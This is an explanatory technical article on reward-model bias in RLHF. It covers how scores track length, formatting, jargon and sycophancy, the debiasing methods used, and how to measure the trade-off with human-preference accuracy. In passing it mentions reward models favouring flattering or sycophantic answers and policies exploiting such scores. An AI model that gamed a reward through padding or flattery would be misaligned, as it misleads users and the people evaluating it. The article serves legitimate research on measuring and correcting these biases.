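# Does debiasing a reward model cost agreement with human preferences? How the trade-off is measured

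## Reward models, surface features and the ways to debias them

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt, estimating how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models because tuning a language model takes far more judgements than people can supply. People compare a limited number of responses, and developers train the reward model on their choices. Developers then use its scores to train the language model, called the policy, to produce higher-scoring responses. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers can also use a reward model without further training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

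A reward model's scores often depend on surface features, which are measurable properties of a response other than its substance. Length, bold type, bullet points, flattery and a confident tone can all raise a score. Debiasing is any change to the data, the training, the model's internals or the scores that aims to weaken this dependence. It might bring the scores closer to human judgement or take them further away, depending partly on what "debiased" means and partly on how the method works.

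### Training on comparisons

The training data are triples: a prompt $x$, a response $y_w$ that someone preferred, and a response $y_l$ that they rejected. The usual reward model, as Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, describe it, is a language model with one extra linear layer on top. This layer, the reward head, turns the model's internal representation of prompt and response into a single number $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, converts two scores into a probability:

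$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training then minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over the pairs. This loss is small when the preferred response leads by a wide margin and large when it trails. Only differences between responses to the same prompt matter, so a score of, say, −3 means nothing by itself.

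Reward models are usually tested on preference accuracy, the share of response pairs held out of training in which the model scores the preferred response higher. Random guessing gets 50%. The measure doesn't depend on how much higher the score is.

The loss does not distinguish between the reasons a response won. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often the rule "pick the longer response" matches the label in three preference datasets. The rule matched 55.7% of labels for human judgements of answers to open-ended questions, 59.6% for Stack Exchange answers ranked by upvotes, and 63.1% for synthetic dialogues. A model that only compared lengths would therefore do better than chance on all three.

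Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, show why ordinary training may be unable to distinguish such a shortcut from quality. Suppose a response's probability of winning depends on a weighted sum of its quality and some artifact of format, and the two are perfectly correlated. Weight can then move from quality to the artifact without changing any predicted probability, so the data cannot determine which weighting is right. Perfect correlation is an extreme case of a real problem, and Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that a larger sample does not remove it.

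### A score that follows the format

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) includes an example in which the prompt asks why leaves change colour in autumn. One response opens with "Sure!", runs to several paragraphs with phrases in bold, and attributes the colours to an "autumn hormone" that does not exist. The other correctly explains in two sentences that plants stop making chlorophyll as daylight decreases, and that other pigments then become visible. FsfairX, an open reward model built on Llama 3, scored the wrong response higher, at −3.0312 against −3.0468 for the right one. The paper's debiasing method reversed the order, with scores of −3.1250 for the wrong response and −3.0625 for the right one.

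This pair is feature-opposed for length, meaning that the response people should prefer has less of the feature. In a feature-aligned pair, the preferred response has more of it. A model that only counted characters would get every length-aligned pair right and every length-opposed pair wrong.

In the example, FsfairX gave the wrong response a 50.4% chance of winning before debiasing and 48.4% after, under the Bradley-Terry formula. Both probabilities are close to 50%, but preference accuracy counts the first result as wrong and the second as right. One pair also can't show which feature moved the score, because these two responses differ in length, bold type, paragraphing, exclamation marks and correctness.

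### What "unbiased" means

Papers on debiasing use the word "unbiased" for three different properties, and a reward model can have one of them without the others.

In some papers, a debiased reward model is one with **no correlation** between score and feature. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) computes the correlation between a response's score and its length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and trains the model to bring it to zero. Correlation is easy to compute on any set of scored responses, but it depends on those responses as much as on the model. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a test set in which negative reviews also happen to contain more typos. Comparing the average scores of positive and negative reviews then mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of typos, and can show a large effect of sentiment even if the model ignores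 sentiment.

Elsewhere it means **invariance**: the score does not change when only the surface feature changes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, who reserve the word "debiased" for this property, write it as

$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

where $T(z)$ is the prompt and response as they would have been if the feature had the value $z$. They point out that statistical independence between score and feature is necessary for invariance but does not guarantee it.

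A direct test of invariance needs pairs of responses that differ only in the feature being tested, and such pairs rarely occur naturally. Reber's team has a language model rewrite each response to change the feature, then rewrite the result to change it back. They compare the two rewrites, not the original, so that incidental edits such as corrected typos cancel. On several leading reward models, the estimated effects of length were much smaller with this method than with the simple comparison of averages. The new estimate is also an average, however, so an effect of zero could still hide gains on some prompts and losses on others.

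*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower version of invariance. Its stated target is that length has no effect when correctness stays fixed, "not global length neutrality". On school mathematics problems, a reward model should pick the correct answer over a wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or padded.

In the remaining sense, a debiased reward model gives a feature **the same weight that people give it**. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) build pairs of responses in which one has an artificially amplified feature, and count how often the reward model scores that one higher. Their ideal is for this rate to match the rate at which people choose the amplified response, so the model should somewhat favour lists if people do. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025)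 aims to remove length bias, but even it leaves open whether the true correlation between length and human preference is zero, since people often favour detailed answers.

A small calculation shows how these properties conflict. Let $q$ be the quality of a response and $\ell$ its length, both scaled to have mean zero and variance one, and let their correlation be $c > 0$ because thorough answers tend to be longer. The score $r = q$ is invariant to padding, but its correlation with length is $c$. Removing that correlation by subtracting a multiple of length gives $r = q - c\,\ell$, which penalizes the longer of two equally good responses. If people like some length for its own sake, the score that matches their preferences is $r = q + h\,\ell$ with $h > 0$, which correlates with length and rises with padding.

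Debiasing over-corrects when it leaves a reward model giving a feature less weight than people do, or penalising it. Fein and colleagues found that several recent reward models, trained on data curated to remove a preference for verbosity, instead penalise it so much that they score concise wrong answers above verbose correct ones.

### Methods that retrain the reward model

The simplest remedy is to balance the data. Singhal and colleagues grouped training pairs by the difference in length between the preferred and the rejected response, then dropped pairs until each difference was as common as its opposite. For example, they kept equal numbers of pairs in which the preferred response was 20 tokens longer and 20 tokens shorter. Length then no longer predicts the label across the dataset. Balancing discards data and does not always work. On the synthetic dialogues, it reduced the correlation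 between score and length only from 0.67 to 0.62.

Augmentation adds pairs instead of removing them. In RRM, Liu and colleagues take a prompt and its two responses, then add responses borrowed from other prompts. They label a response written for the prompt as better than a borrowed one, and two borrowed responses as tied. A borrowed response loses to one written for the prompt even if it is long, polished and full of bold type, so format no longer reliably predicts the winner. The ties teach the model to ignore differences in format when neither response addresses the prompt. One advantage of this method is that nobody has to list the offending features in advance. However, the added pairs mostly test relevance, which is easier to judge than which of two relevant responses is better.

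Other augmentation schemes target named features. Bharadwaj and colleagues add pairs in which the response with the amplified feature is labeled as worse. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes Crome, a scheme that uses a causal graph to guide how new answers are generated and labeled. The graph separates the attributes that determine an answer's quality from the spurious ones.

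A different approach gives the unwanted feature a place of its own in the model and then removes that part. ODIN has two reward heads on one shared language model, a quality head $r^Q$ and a length head $r^L$. The ordinary ranking loss applies to their sum, so together they must explain the human choices. A second term,

$$\big|\rho(r^Q, \ell)\big| - \rho(r^L, \ell)$$

where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation, pushes the quality head towards zero correlation with length and the length head towards full correlation. A third term keeps the weight vectors of the two heads at right angles. When the policy trains, developers discard the length head and use $r^Q$ alone. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, had earlier done something similar with two separate models. A small one, with noise added to its input to blur the meaning of the text, was meant to absorb the effect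 of length while a larger one learned the rest, and only the larger one went on to score the policy.

Training penalties keep a single head and add a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{debiasing}}$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the correction relative to fitting the human choices. Wang and colleagues sort responses into bins by length and penalise differences between the bins' score distributions, using a statistical distance called maximum mean discrepancy. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) object that forcing distributions to match can reduce differences between groups of responses that deserve different scores, and that a Pearson correlation, as in ODIN, captures only linear relationships. Their penalty uses mutual information,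 which captures dependence of any form. A small auxiliary network learns to predict the surface feature from the reward model's internal representation of a pair, while the reward model learns to make that representation less informative about the feature. Removing all information about the feature from the representation would also remove it from the scores, which are computed from that representation.

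### Methods that correct a finished reward model

Retraining is expensive, and many teams use reward models that someone else built. The cheapest correction is a length penalty on the score,

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\,|y|$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the response. Huang's and Shinoda's teams both test it with $\alpha = 0.001$ per character. In the autumn-leaves pair, the wrong response's lead of 0.0156 would vanish once it was 16 characters longer than the right one, and it is longer by hundreds. The same deduction would have applied had the long response been the correct one.

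Lamparth and colleagues give the general form of such corrections, which is to fit the score as a linear function of all the measured features, then subtract the target feature multiplied by its coefficient. That coefficient is the reward model's reliance on the feature, meaning how much the score changes with it when the other measured features are held fixed. The subtraction brings the reliance to exactly zero on the data used for the fit, but not necessarily on other data.

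Locally weighted regression replaces the straight line with a curve. Huang and colleagues assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. They estimate the typical score $\hat r(\ell)$ at each length by fitting a short line through the responses of similar length, with the nearest ones weighing most. The corrected margin between two responses is

$$\Delta' = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \big(\hat r(\ell_1) - \hat r(\ell_2)\big)$$

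When a reward model has little length bias, the curve is nearly flat and the correction hardly changes its scores. Correcting 300,000 scored responses takes 30 seconds on one processor. The method's weakness is that it assumes the true margin averages zero whatever the two lengths are, which means longer responses are no better on average. Where they are better, the regression removes reward for real quality along with the bias.

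Activation editing works inside the model. Fein and colleagues average the final internal representation over verbose correct answers and over concise correct answers, and take the difference between the two averages as a direction $p$, scaled to length one. They then remove that direction from every representation $h$ before it reaches the reward head:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

For a linear head with weights $w$, this is the same as editing the weights, because $w^\top h' = \big(w - \alpha\,(w^\top p)\,p\big)^\top h$. At full strength, $\alpha = 1$, the head's output no longer depends on the direction, whether the direction previously raised or lowered the reward. The edit can therefore reduce a bias against verbosity as well as a bias toward it, while a length penalty would make a bias against verbosity worse.

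Shinoda and colleagues edit the individual neurons whose activity correlates most strongly, positively or negatively, with five surface features: length, paragraph breaks, bold type, exclamation marks and word overlap with the prompt. These neurons make up less than 2% of the total, and the method fixes each one at its median value so that it contributes the same to every response. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, argue that directly suppressing activations damages the model because activations mix style with other information. They instead use a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the activations as a large set of features, few of which are active at once, and suppress only the features linked to style.

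Every debiasing method removes a cue that was sometimes right. If nothing else changes, accuracy tends to rise on feature-opposed pairs and fall on feature-aligned ones, so the change in overall accuracy depends on how many of each the test set contains. A retrained model may also recover some of the lost accuracy by making better use of the responses' content. The quantity to measure is therefore the net change in how often the reward model agrees with people when it depends less on a surface feature.

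## Deciding how much a surface feature should count

Before measuring how much debiasing reduces a reward model's agreement with human preferences, a tester has to decide whether the model should ignore the feature or give it as much weight as people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues chose the second target. Their study shows how to find the weight people give a feature and how debiasing can make the model give it less weight than people do.

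### Comparing a model with people, one feature at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features: length, structure (lists in place of prose), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user and praising them) and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). They used 100 prompts for each feature. The prompts for length, structure and jargon were one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote. Each sycophancy prompt expressed an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The vagueness prompts were research questions about language processing, for which a vague answer is clearly worse.

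GPT-4o answered each prompt, then used Reber and colleagues' double-rewriting method to produce one version of the answer with the feature amplified and one plain version. For length, it was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else. Three people judged each pair, with ties allowed, and the majority decided. The judges were crowd workers for four of the features and three of the paper's authors for vagueness.

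Write $\Delta_i$ for the reward model's score of the amplified response in pair $i$ minus its score of the plain one. Let $h_i$ be 1 if the human majority chose the amplified response and 0 otherwise. Over $N$ pairs,

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0], \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|$$

Skew is how often the model scores the amplified response higher. Human skew is the average of $h_i$. Miscalibration is how often the model and the majority disagree about a pair. It is at least as large as the gap between the two skews, and can be much larger. For example, if people choose the list on 50 prompts out of 100 and the model scores the list higher on the other 50, both skews are 50% but miscalibration is 100%.

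The study tested four open reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference data. On average, they scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The models scored the more structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. The models scored the more sycophantic version higher somewhat less often than people chose it. Miscalibration, the share of pairs in which the models' scores went against the human majority, averaged 39.4% across the five features.

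The paper also correlates the difference in each feature with the choice made. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the models, so on average people mildly disliked the features that tended to raise the models' scores. The human average includes features people like, such as structure, as well as features they dislike.

Some of this probably came from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response contained jargon, that response was preferred 54.4% of the time. Yet when jargon was added to one of two otherwise similar answers, people mostly rejected the answer with jargon. The paper suggests that a feature is more noticeable in isolation than in ordinary data, where it is mixed with other differences. So the weight a regression estimates from ordinary preference data may not be the weight people give to the feature itself.

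The human labels are noisy, too. The paper's agreement rate counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so three voters tossing coins would average 75%. The rate was 85.7% for vagueness and 80.7% for structure, but only 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length. Single votes for a tie could explain the figures below 75%. People clearly chose the longer version less than half the time, but the labels give little information about which prompts were the exceptions.

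### Why debiasing made two features worse

To debias the models, Bharadwaj's team took training pairs in which neither response had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. They then fine-tuned each model on 500 to 1,000 of these new pairs per feature, for some features with extra examples from Chatbot Arena. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between model and human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. The separate results varied widely:

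| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The paper attributes this to over-correction. The response with the feature loses in every added pair, so training pushes the model away from the feature regardless of its initial preference. For vagueness and jargon, the models started far above the human rate, and the push brought them closer to it. For structure they started level with the human rate, and for sycophancy below it, so the same push moved them away from it.

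With fewer than a hundred usable pairs per feature, the two rises and the fall for length could all be due to chance. The average improvement comes entirely from vagueness and jargon. Average miscalibration across the other three features rose by 1.7 points.

The length result also shows why reporting both measures is useful. Skew moved 15 points towards the human rate, but agreement on individual pairs hardly changed. The model now scored the longer version higher about 45% of the time, closer to people's 34%, but often on different prompts from those where people chose it.

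The team also trained models to correct length, jargon and vagueness together, since correction had helped with each of these features. Length skew fell to 45.2%, jargon skew to just over 23% and vagueness skew from about 61% to 38.5%. Average scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell by about 0.9%. A tester can select features before training by measuring the model's skew and people's skew on each one, then correcting only those where the model's is larger. A separate check is needed to see whether the correction makes the model rely more on some other feature.

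Matching the human rate can be the wrong goal when the human labels are noisy. Suppose people mildly dislike padding on every prompt, and chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs only because raters are inconsistent. The best model would then score the shorter version higher every time, so its skew would be zero and it would agree with the majority on 66.3% of pairs. If instead a third of the prompts really call for a longer answer, the best model would have a skew of about a third. Distinguishing these cases takes many judgements of the same pair, and three are too few.

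### When removing a feature raises agreement

A simple model shows when full removal helps. It is an illustration, with invented numbers. For a pair of responses, let $q$ be the difference in quality and $\ell$ the difference in length, both scaled to independent standard normal variables. People's preference and the reward model's score difference are

$$U = q + b\,\ell + \varepsilon, \qquad S = q + w\,\ell$$

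Here $b$ is the weight people give to length, $w$ is the weight the reward model gives it, and $\varepsilon$ is noise in human choices, independent of the rest, with variance $s^2$. The two agree when $U$ and $S$ have the same sign. For two normal variables with mean zero and correlation $\rho$, this happens with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}, \qquad \text{where} \quad \rho = \frac{1 + b\,w}{\sqrt{(1 + b^2 + s^2)(1 + w^2)}}$$

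With $b = 0.3$ and $s^2 = 1$, agreement is as follows:

| Weight on length in the reward model ($w$) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| 0.8 (far too much) | 73.4% |
| 0.3 (the same as people) | 75.7% |
| 0 (full removal) | 74.3% |
| −0.3 (a penalty on length) | 70.6% |

Removing length from the model with $w = 0.8$ gains 0.9 points, while reducing its weight to the human level would gain 2.3. Making the weight negative, which penalizes length, gives the worst result of the four weights.

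To find where removal breaks even, compare $\rho$ at some positive $w$ with $\rho$ at zero. The noise term is the same in both and cancels. Removal raises agreement when

$$\frac{1 + b\,w}{\sqrt{1 + w^2}} < 1$$

Squaring both sides and simplifying gives, for $b$ between 0 and 1,

$$w > \frac{2b}{1 - b^2}$$

For $b = 0.3$ the threshold is 0.66, so ignoring length completely improves agreement only if the reward model gives length more than twice the weight people do. If the model's weight is moderately too high, say 0.5, removing it lowers agreement even though the model was biased. If $b$ is zero or negative, removing any positive weight improves agreement.

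The sign of $b$ depends on the pairs. In Bharadwaj's length pairs, where the extra words were meant to add nothing, people usually chose the shorter version, which corresponds to a negative $b$. In ordinary pairs, longer answers often contain more information, so $b$ is likely to be positive. The same correction could therefore raise agreement on one test set and lower it on another.

In the illustration, length and quality are also independent. If longer answers tend to be better, forcing the correlation between score and length to zero makes $w$ negative, which reduces agreement with human preferences more than ignoring length would.

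Results from automatic evaluation are mixed. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a language model judges other models' answers against reference answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) fits a regression to the judge's verdicts to predict what they would be if both answers were equally long. This adjustment brought the benchmark's rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98.

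Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found the opposite with a different test. They had GPT-4 write concise and detailed answers, and 25 professionals and researchers from the technology industry compared these with GPT-4's ordinary answers. The concise answers won 10.8% of comparisons when people judged them, 16.0% with an automatic judge without length control, and 35.2% with length control. The detailed answers won 61.6%, 65.8% and 54.1%, respectively. In both cases, the automatic judge was closer to people without length control.

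The two tests measure different things. A ranking of many models can improve when the correction stops wordy models from ranking too high. Hu's answers came from one model and differed mainly in how much information they gave, which people cared about a great deal. Both tests used language models as judges, not reward models that give a single score, but the same arithmetic applies to reward models.

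### What people like about long answers

Hu and colleagues explain the preference for length by splitting a response's quality into two parts. One is desirability, which covers correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity and does not depend on length. The other is the amount of information, which they estimate with conditional entropy and which grows with length. As a test, they repeated GPT-4's answer three times in a row, which added words but no information, and GPT-4 as judge rated the result below the original. Length also helped only up to a point. With the same judge, answers of 600 to 800 words won 71.2% of comparisons, while answers of 800 to 1,000 words won 67.0%.

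They also repeated the human comparison with reference answers from the same length range as the answer being tested. The concise answers' win rate rose from 10.8% to 29.6%, and the detailed answers' fell from 61.6% to 56.0%. The gap between them shrank from about 51 points to 26, so roughly half of it depended on comparing answers of unequal length.

Together with Bharadwaj's 33.7%, these results suggest that people like the information in a longer answer and mildly dislike words that add none. A penalty per character applies equally to informative and uninformative text.

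Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as spurious if the expected true reward, given the prompt and the other measured features, does not depend on it, and as structurally relevant otherwise. Length is hard to classify because it reflects several other things, such as completeness and the number of reasoning steps shown. It may count as relevant under their definition only because completeness was not measured. Separating useful length from padding requires evidence beyond preference data, such as controlled rewrites or verified answers.

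Formatting raises a similar question. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between paired responses, which let them find recurring differences without listing features in advance. They then estimated how much each one changed a response's chance of winning, controlling for the difference in word count. In Chatbot Arena data, headings, lists and bold type raised the win rate by 19 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48 points.

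LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the organisation then running Chatbot Arena, gives formatting a much smaller role. Its regression estimates each model's strength and the effect of each style feature together. The coefficient was 0.249 for length and between 0.019 and 0.031 for lists, headers and bold type. One unit of the normalised length difference multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.28, and one unit of any formatting feature by about 1.03 at most. When the regression left out length, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer answers. Movva's regression, also on Arena data, does not include which model wrote each response, so if stronger models use more Markdown, some of the 19 points may reflect their better answers.

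People also disagree about format. In Community Alignment, the choice between paragraphs and lists was by far the most divisive feature, and Movva's team estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. Fitting a separate weight for each annotator on this feature alone, using up to 16 of that person's conversations, improved predictions of the person's other choices by up to 1.1%. A single value of $b$ averages over these different people, and over prompts that need long and short answers. Some debiasing methods therefore let the weight on length vary with the prompt.

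### Whether human labels are the right standard

One position is that length and structure help readers, so a reward model that ignores them discards something people want. LMSYS writes that, for human preference, "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". A numbered list makes instructions easier to follow, and a worked explanation lets a reader check the answer. LMSYS also concedes that its style control may remove some substance, since step-by-step reasoning can make an answer longer and better.

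There is also evidence that people's overall choices contain information that explicit criteria miss. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the prompt to generate AI-written legal work at three intended levels of quality on 30 tasks, then had practising lawyers assess it. When the lawyers chose the better of two pieces, the resulting order had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended one, compared with 0.150 when they scored the pieces against detailed rubrics. A developer who overrules such choices in favour of a written definition of quality could lose a lot of this information. However, the paper notes that raters can agree with one another because they all respond to the same surface cues.

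The opposing position is that style misleads the annotators themselves, in which case a debiased reward model that agrees with them less often may be the better model. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether style misleads annotators by instructing language models to answer either assertively or cautiously. Crowd workers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The crowd workers missed more errors in assertive answers. They also reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall quality scores, although the researchers point out that good answers may simply seem more assertive.

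Length can mislead people in a similar way. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found that longer explanations made participants more confident in a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, even when the answers were no more accurate. Part of the weight people give to length may therefore be a mistake, which a reward model that matches their preferences would copy.

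Movva and colleagues improved a reward model's safety score by reversing some of its training labels. Chatbot Arena voters tend to vote against refusals, including correct refusals of toxic requests. A reward model trained on their votes scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%. After the team reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed this pattern most strongly, the safety score rose to 46.2%, and the other scores did not fall measurably. Refusal is a matter of substance rather than a surface feature, but the case shows that agreement with the original votes can be the wrong measure.

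Defenders of human labels can reasonably reply that a cue can be informative even if people use it carelessly. Hosking's team also varied how complex the language was. Their own check found fewer factual errors in the more complex answers, but crowd workers' error estimates hardly changed with complexity. A reward model that ignored complexity would lose a real sign of accuracy. The argument that annotators are wrong can also be used to excuse any fall in preference accuracy, so it needs support from something other than the labels, such as a check of the facts.

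Better labels would narrow the dispute. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that annotators under time pressure may fall back on superficial features. For responses with both strengths and weaknesses, it recommends having annotators rate specific qualities separately, or giving them explicit guidance such as putting accuracy before fluency. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) observes that even experts can judge citations lazily, and that many annotation instructions leave the criteria unspecified, especially for experts. It suggests clear rubrics and tools that show annotators the relevant passages of a cited source. A held-out set labelled in this way is a stronger standard than one labelled quickly.

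For some features neither zero weight nor the human weight is right. Fein and colleagues set a target for hedging that depends on whether the answer is correct. Write $C$ for a correct answer, $I$ for an incorrect one, and $+U$ for an added expression of uncertainty. On questions the reward model is able to judge, its scores should satisfy

$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I)$$

A reward model should score a right answer slightly lower when it is hedged, and a wrong answer slightly higher. All five reward models tested instead scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly, and the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was the hedged one. Testing this requires questions with known answers, because knowing which response was preferred doesn't show whether its confidence was justified.

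The target can therefore differ by feature, and the tester should set it before seeing results. Where answers can be checked, a sensible target is that padding or a confident tone never makes a wrong answer score above a right one. Presentation has no answer key, so the better guide is how often people choose the version with more of the feature in controlled pairs. Estimating that rate well takes more data than most studies collect. With 100 pairs, the 95% interval is about 10 points either way, and narrowing it to 5 points takes almost 400 pairs.

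## Measuring the cost on held-out human preferences

Once each feature has a target, the tester scores the same held-out human pairs with the original and the debiased reward model. Overall preference accuracy can hide most of what changed, because debiasing corrects the model's choice on some pairs and introduces errors on others. Testers therefore usually split the pairs by the feature and measure accuracy in each group. The most detailed published measurements of this kind are for length.

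### Splitting the test pairs

For length, counting the tokens in both responses is enough to sort the pairs. Let $p$ be the share of feature-aligned pairs, in which people preferred the longer response, $A$ the model's accuracy on them and $B$ its accuracy on feature-opposed pairs. Leaving out the few pairs of equal length,

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,A + (1-p)\,B$$

Debiasing on length usually lowers $A$ and raises $B$. The total rises only if

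$$\text{gain in } B \;>\; \frac{p}{1-p} \times \text{loss in } A$$

In the test set of *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, 58% of pairs are aligned, meaning the longer answer is the preferred one. Overall accuracy therefore rises only if each point lost on aligned pairs is matched by a gain of more than 1.38 points on opposed pairs. In the test set of *ODIN*, 66% of pairs are aligned, and the required gain is more than 1.94 points. In WebGPT, a set of human judgements of answers to open-ended questions, the longer answer won 55.7% of the time, so the required gain is more than 1.26 points.

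A model that loses 12 points of accuracy on aligned pairs and gains 19 on opposed pairs gains 1.0 point overall when 58% of pairs are aligned, but loses 1.5 points when 66% are. Anyone who knows a model's accuracy on both kinds of pairs can repeat this calculation for their own data. A test set with only opposed pairs, such as the Arena-StyleConflict set in *BiasReducer* (2026), doesn't measure the loss on aligned pairs.

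The two accuracies also give the rate at which the model scores the longer response higher:

$$L = p\,A + (1-p)(1-B)$$

People prefer the longer response at a rate of $p$. A rule that always picks the longer response has $A = 100\%$ and $B = 0$, so its accuracy is $p$ and its $L$ is 100%. Comparing $L$ with $p$ is a quick check for over-correction that needs no new data.

Shinoda and colleagues also apply this split to paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and word overlap, but they use a standard benchmark rather than ordinary human votes.

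### The cost of removing length everywhere

In early experiments by Singhal and colleagues, balancing the training data by length lowered accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6% on WebGPT, from 70% to 61.9% on Stack Exchange answers and from 80% to 73.1% on synthetic dialogues. On WebGPT, the balanced model did worse than always picking the longer response. Balancing also shrinks the training set, which may account for part of the loss. A second method, which kept only the pairs where an earlier model had low confidence, about half the data, also lowered accuracy on all three datasets.

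One of their methods did not reduce accuracy. For each prompt, they added a training pair in which the rejected response was preferred to a response from a different prompt. Accuracy was 62.5% on WebGPT, 72.6% on Stack Exchange and 80% on the dialogues, as good as ordinary training or slightly better. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to 0.35 on WebGPT, from 0.55 to 0.37 on Stack Exchange and from 0.67 to 0.43 on the dialogues. So weakening the dependence on length does not have to reduce accuracy, although none of these correlations came close to zero.

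Their analysis of training suggests why balancing reduced agreement with human preferences so much. They tracked the margin between the preferred and rejected responses over several passes through the data. The margin stayed near zero on most pairs. Where the model was confident, it mostly followed length, even when it was wrong. A model like this has learned little else that it can use to predict preferences once length stops helping.

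*ODIN* reported a much smaller loss of accuracy. On OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.2%. It fell from 86.8% to 82.4% on aligned pairs and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% on opposed pairs. Accuracy on opposed pairs therefore rose 1.39 points for each point lost on aligned pairs, less than the 1.94 needed to keep overall accuracy from falling. The paper describes the overall drop as insignificant compared with the fall in the rank correlation between score and length, from 0.42 to about 0.01.

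Despite that near-zero correlation, the debiased model still favored longer responses more often than people did. The two accuracies imply that it scored the longer response higher in 73% of pairs and the ordinary model did so in 78%, while people preferred the longer response in 66%. The likely reason is that ODIN computes its correlation over a batch of responses to many prompts. A model can score longer responses higher within each prompt and still show no correlation overall if responses to prompts that attract long answers get lower scores. Singhal's team computed their correlation within sets of eight responses to the same prompt, which is closer to how people use a reward model.

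In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) compared length balancing, ODIN and a new adaptive method under the same conditions. They trained all the reward models on WebGPT, starting from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. The failure rate is the share of pairs a model gets wrong.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Failure rate, aligned pairs | Failure rate, opposed pairs |
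|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Length balancing | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive weighting | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Balancing and ODIN more than doubled the failure rate on aligned pairs, and total accuracy fell by 3.2 and 4.3 points. The failure rates do not combine exactly to give the totals. Solving for $p$ gives values from 0.50 to 0.61 depending on the row, so it is safer to treat the totals and the failure rates as separate measurements.

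The rate $L$ hardly depends on which of these shares is right. Across the range, the ordinary model scored the longer response higher in 72% to 74% of pairs, the balanced model in 46% to 48%, ODIN in 47% to 49% and the adaptive model in 58% to 61%. People preferred the longer response in more than half of the pairs, so the balanced model and ODIN over-corrected here. But ODIN under-corrected on its own test set, so a method's result on one dataset may not hold on another.

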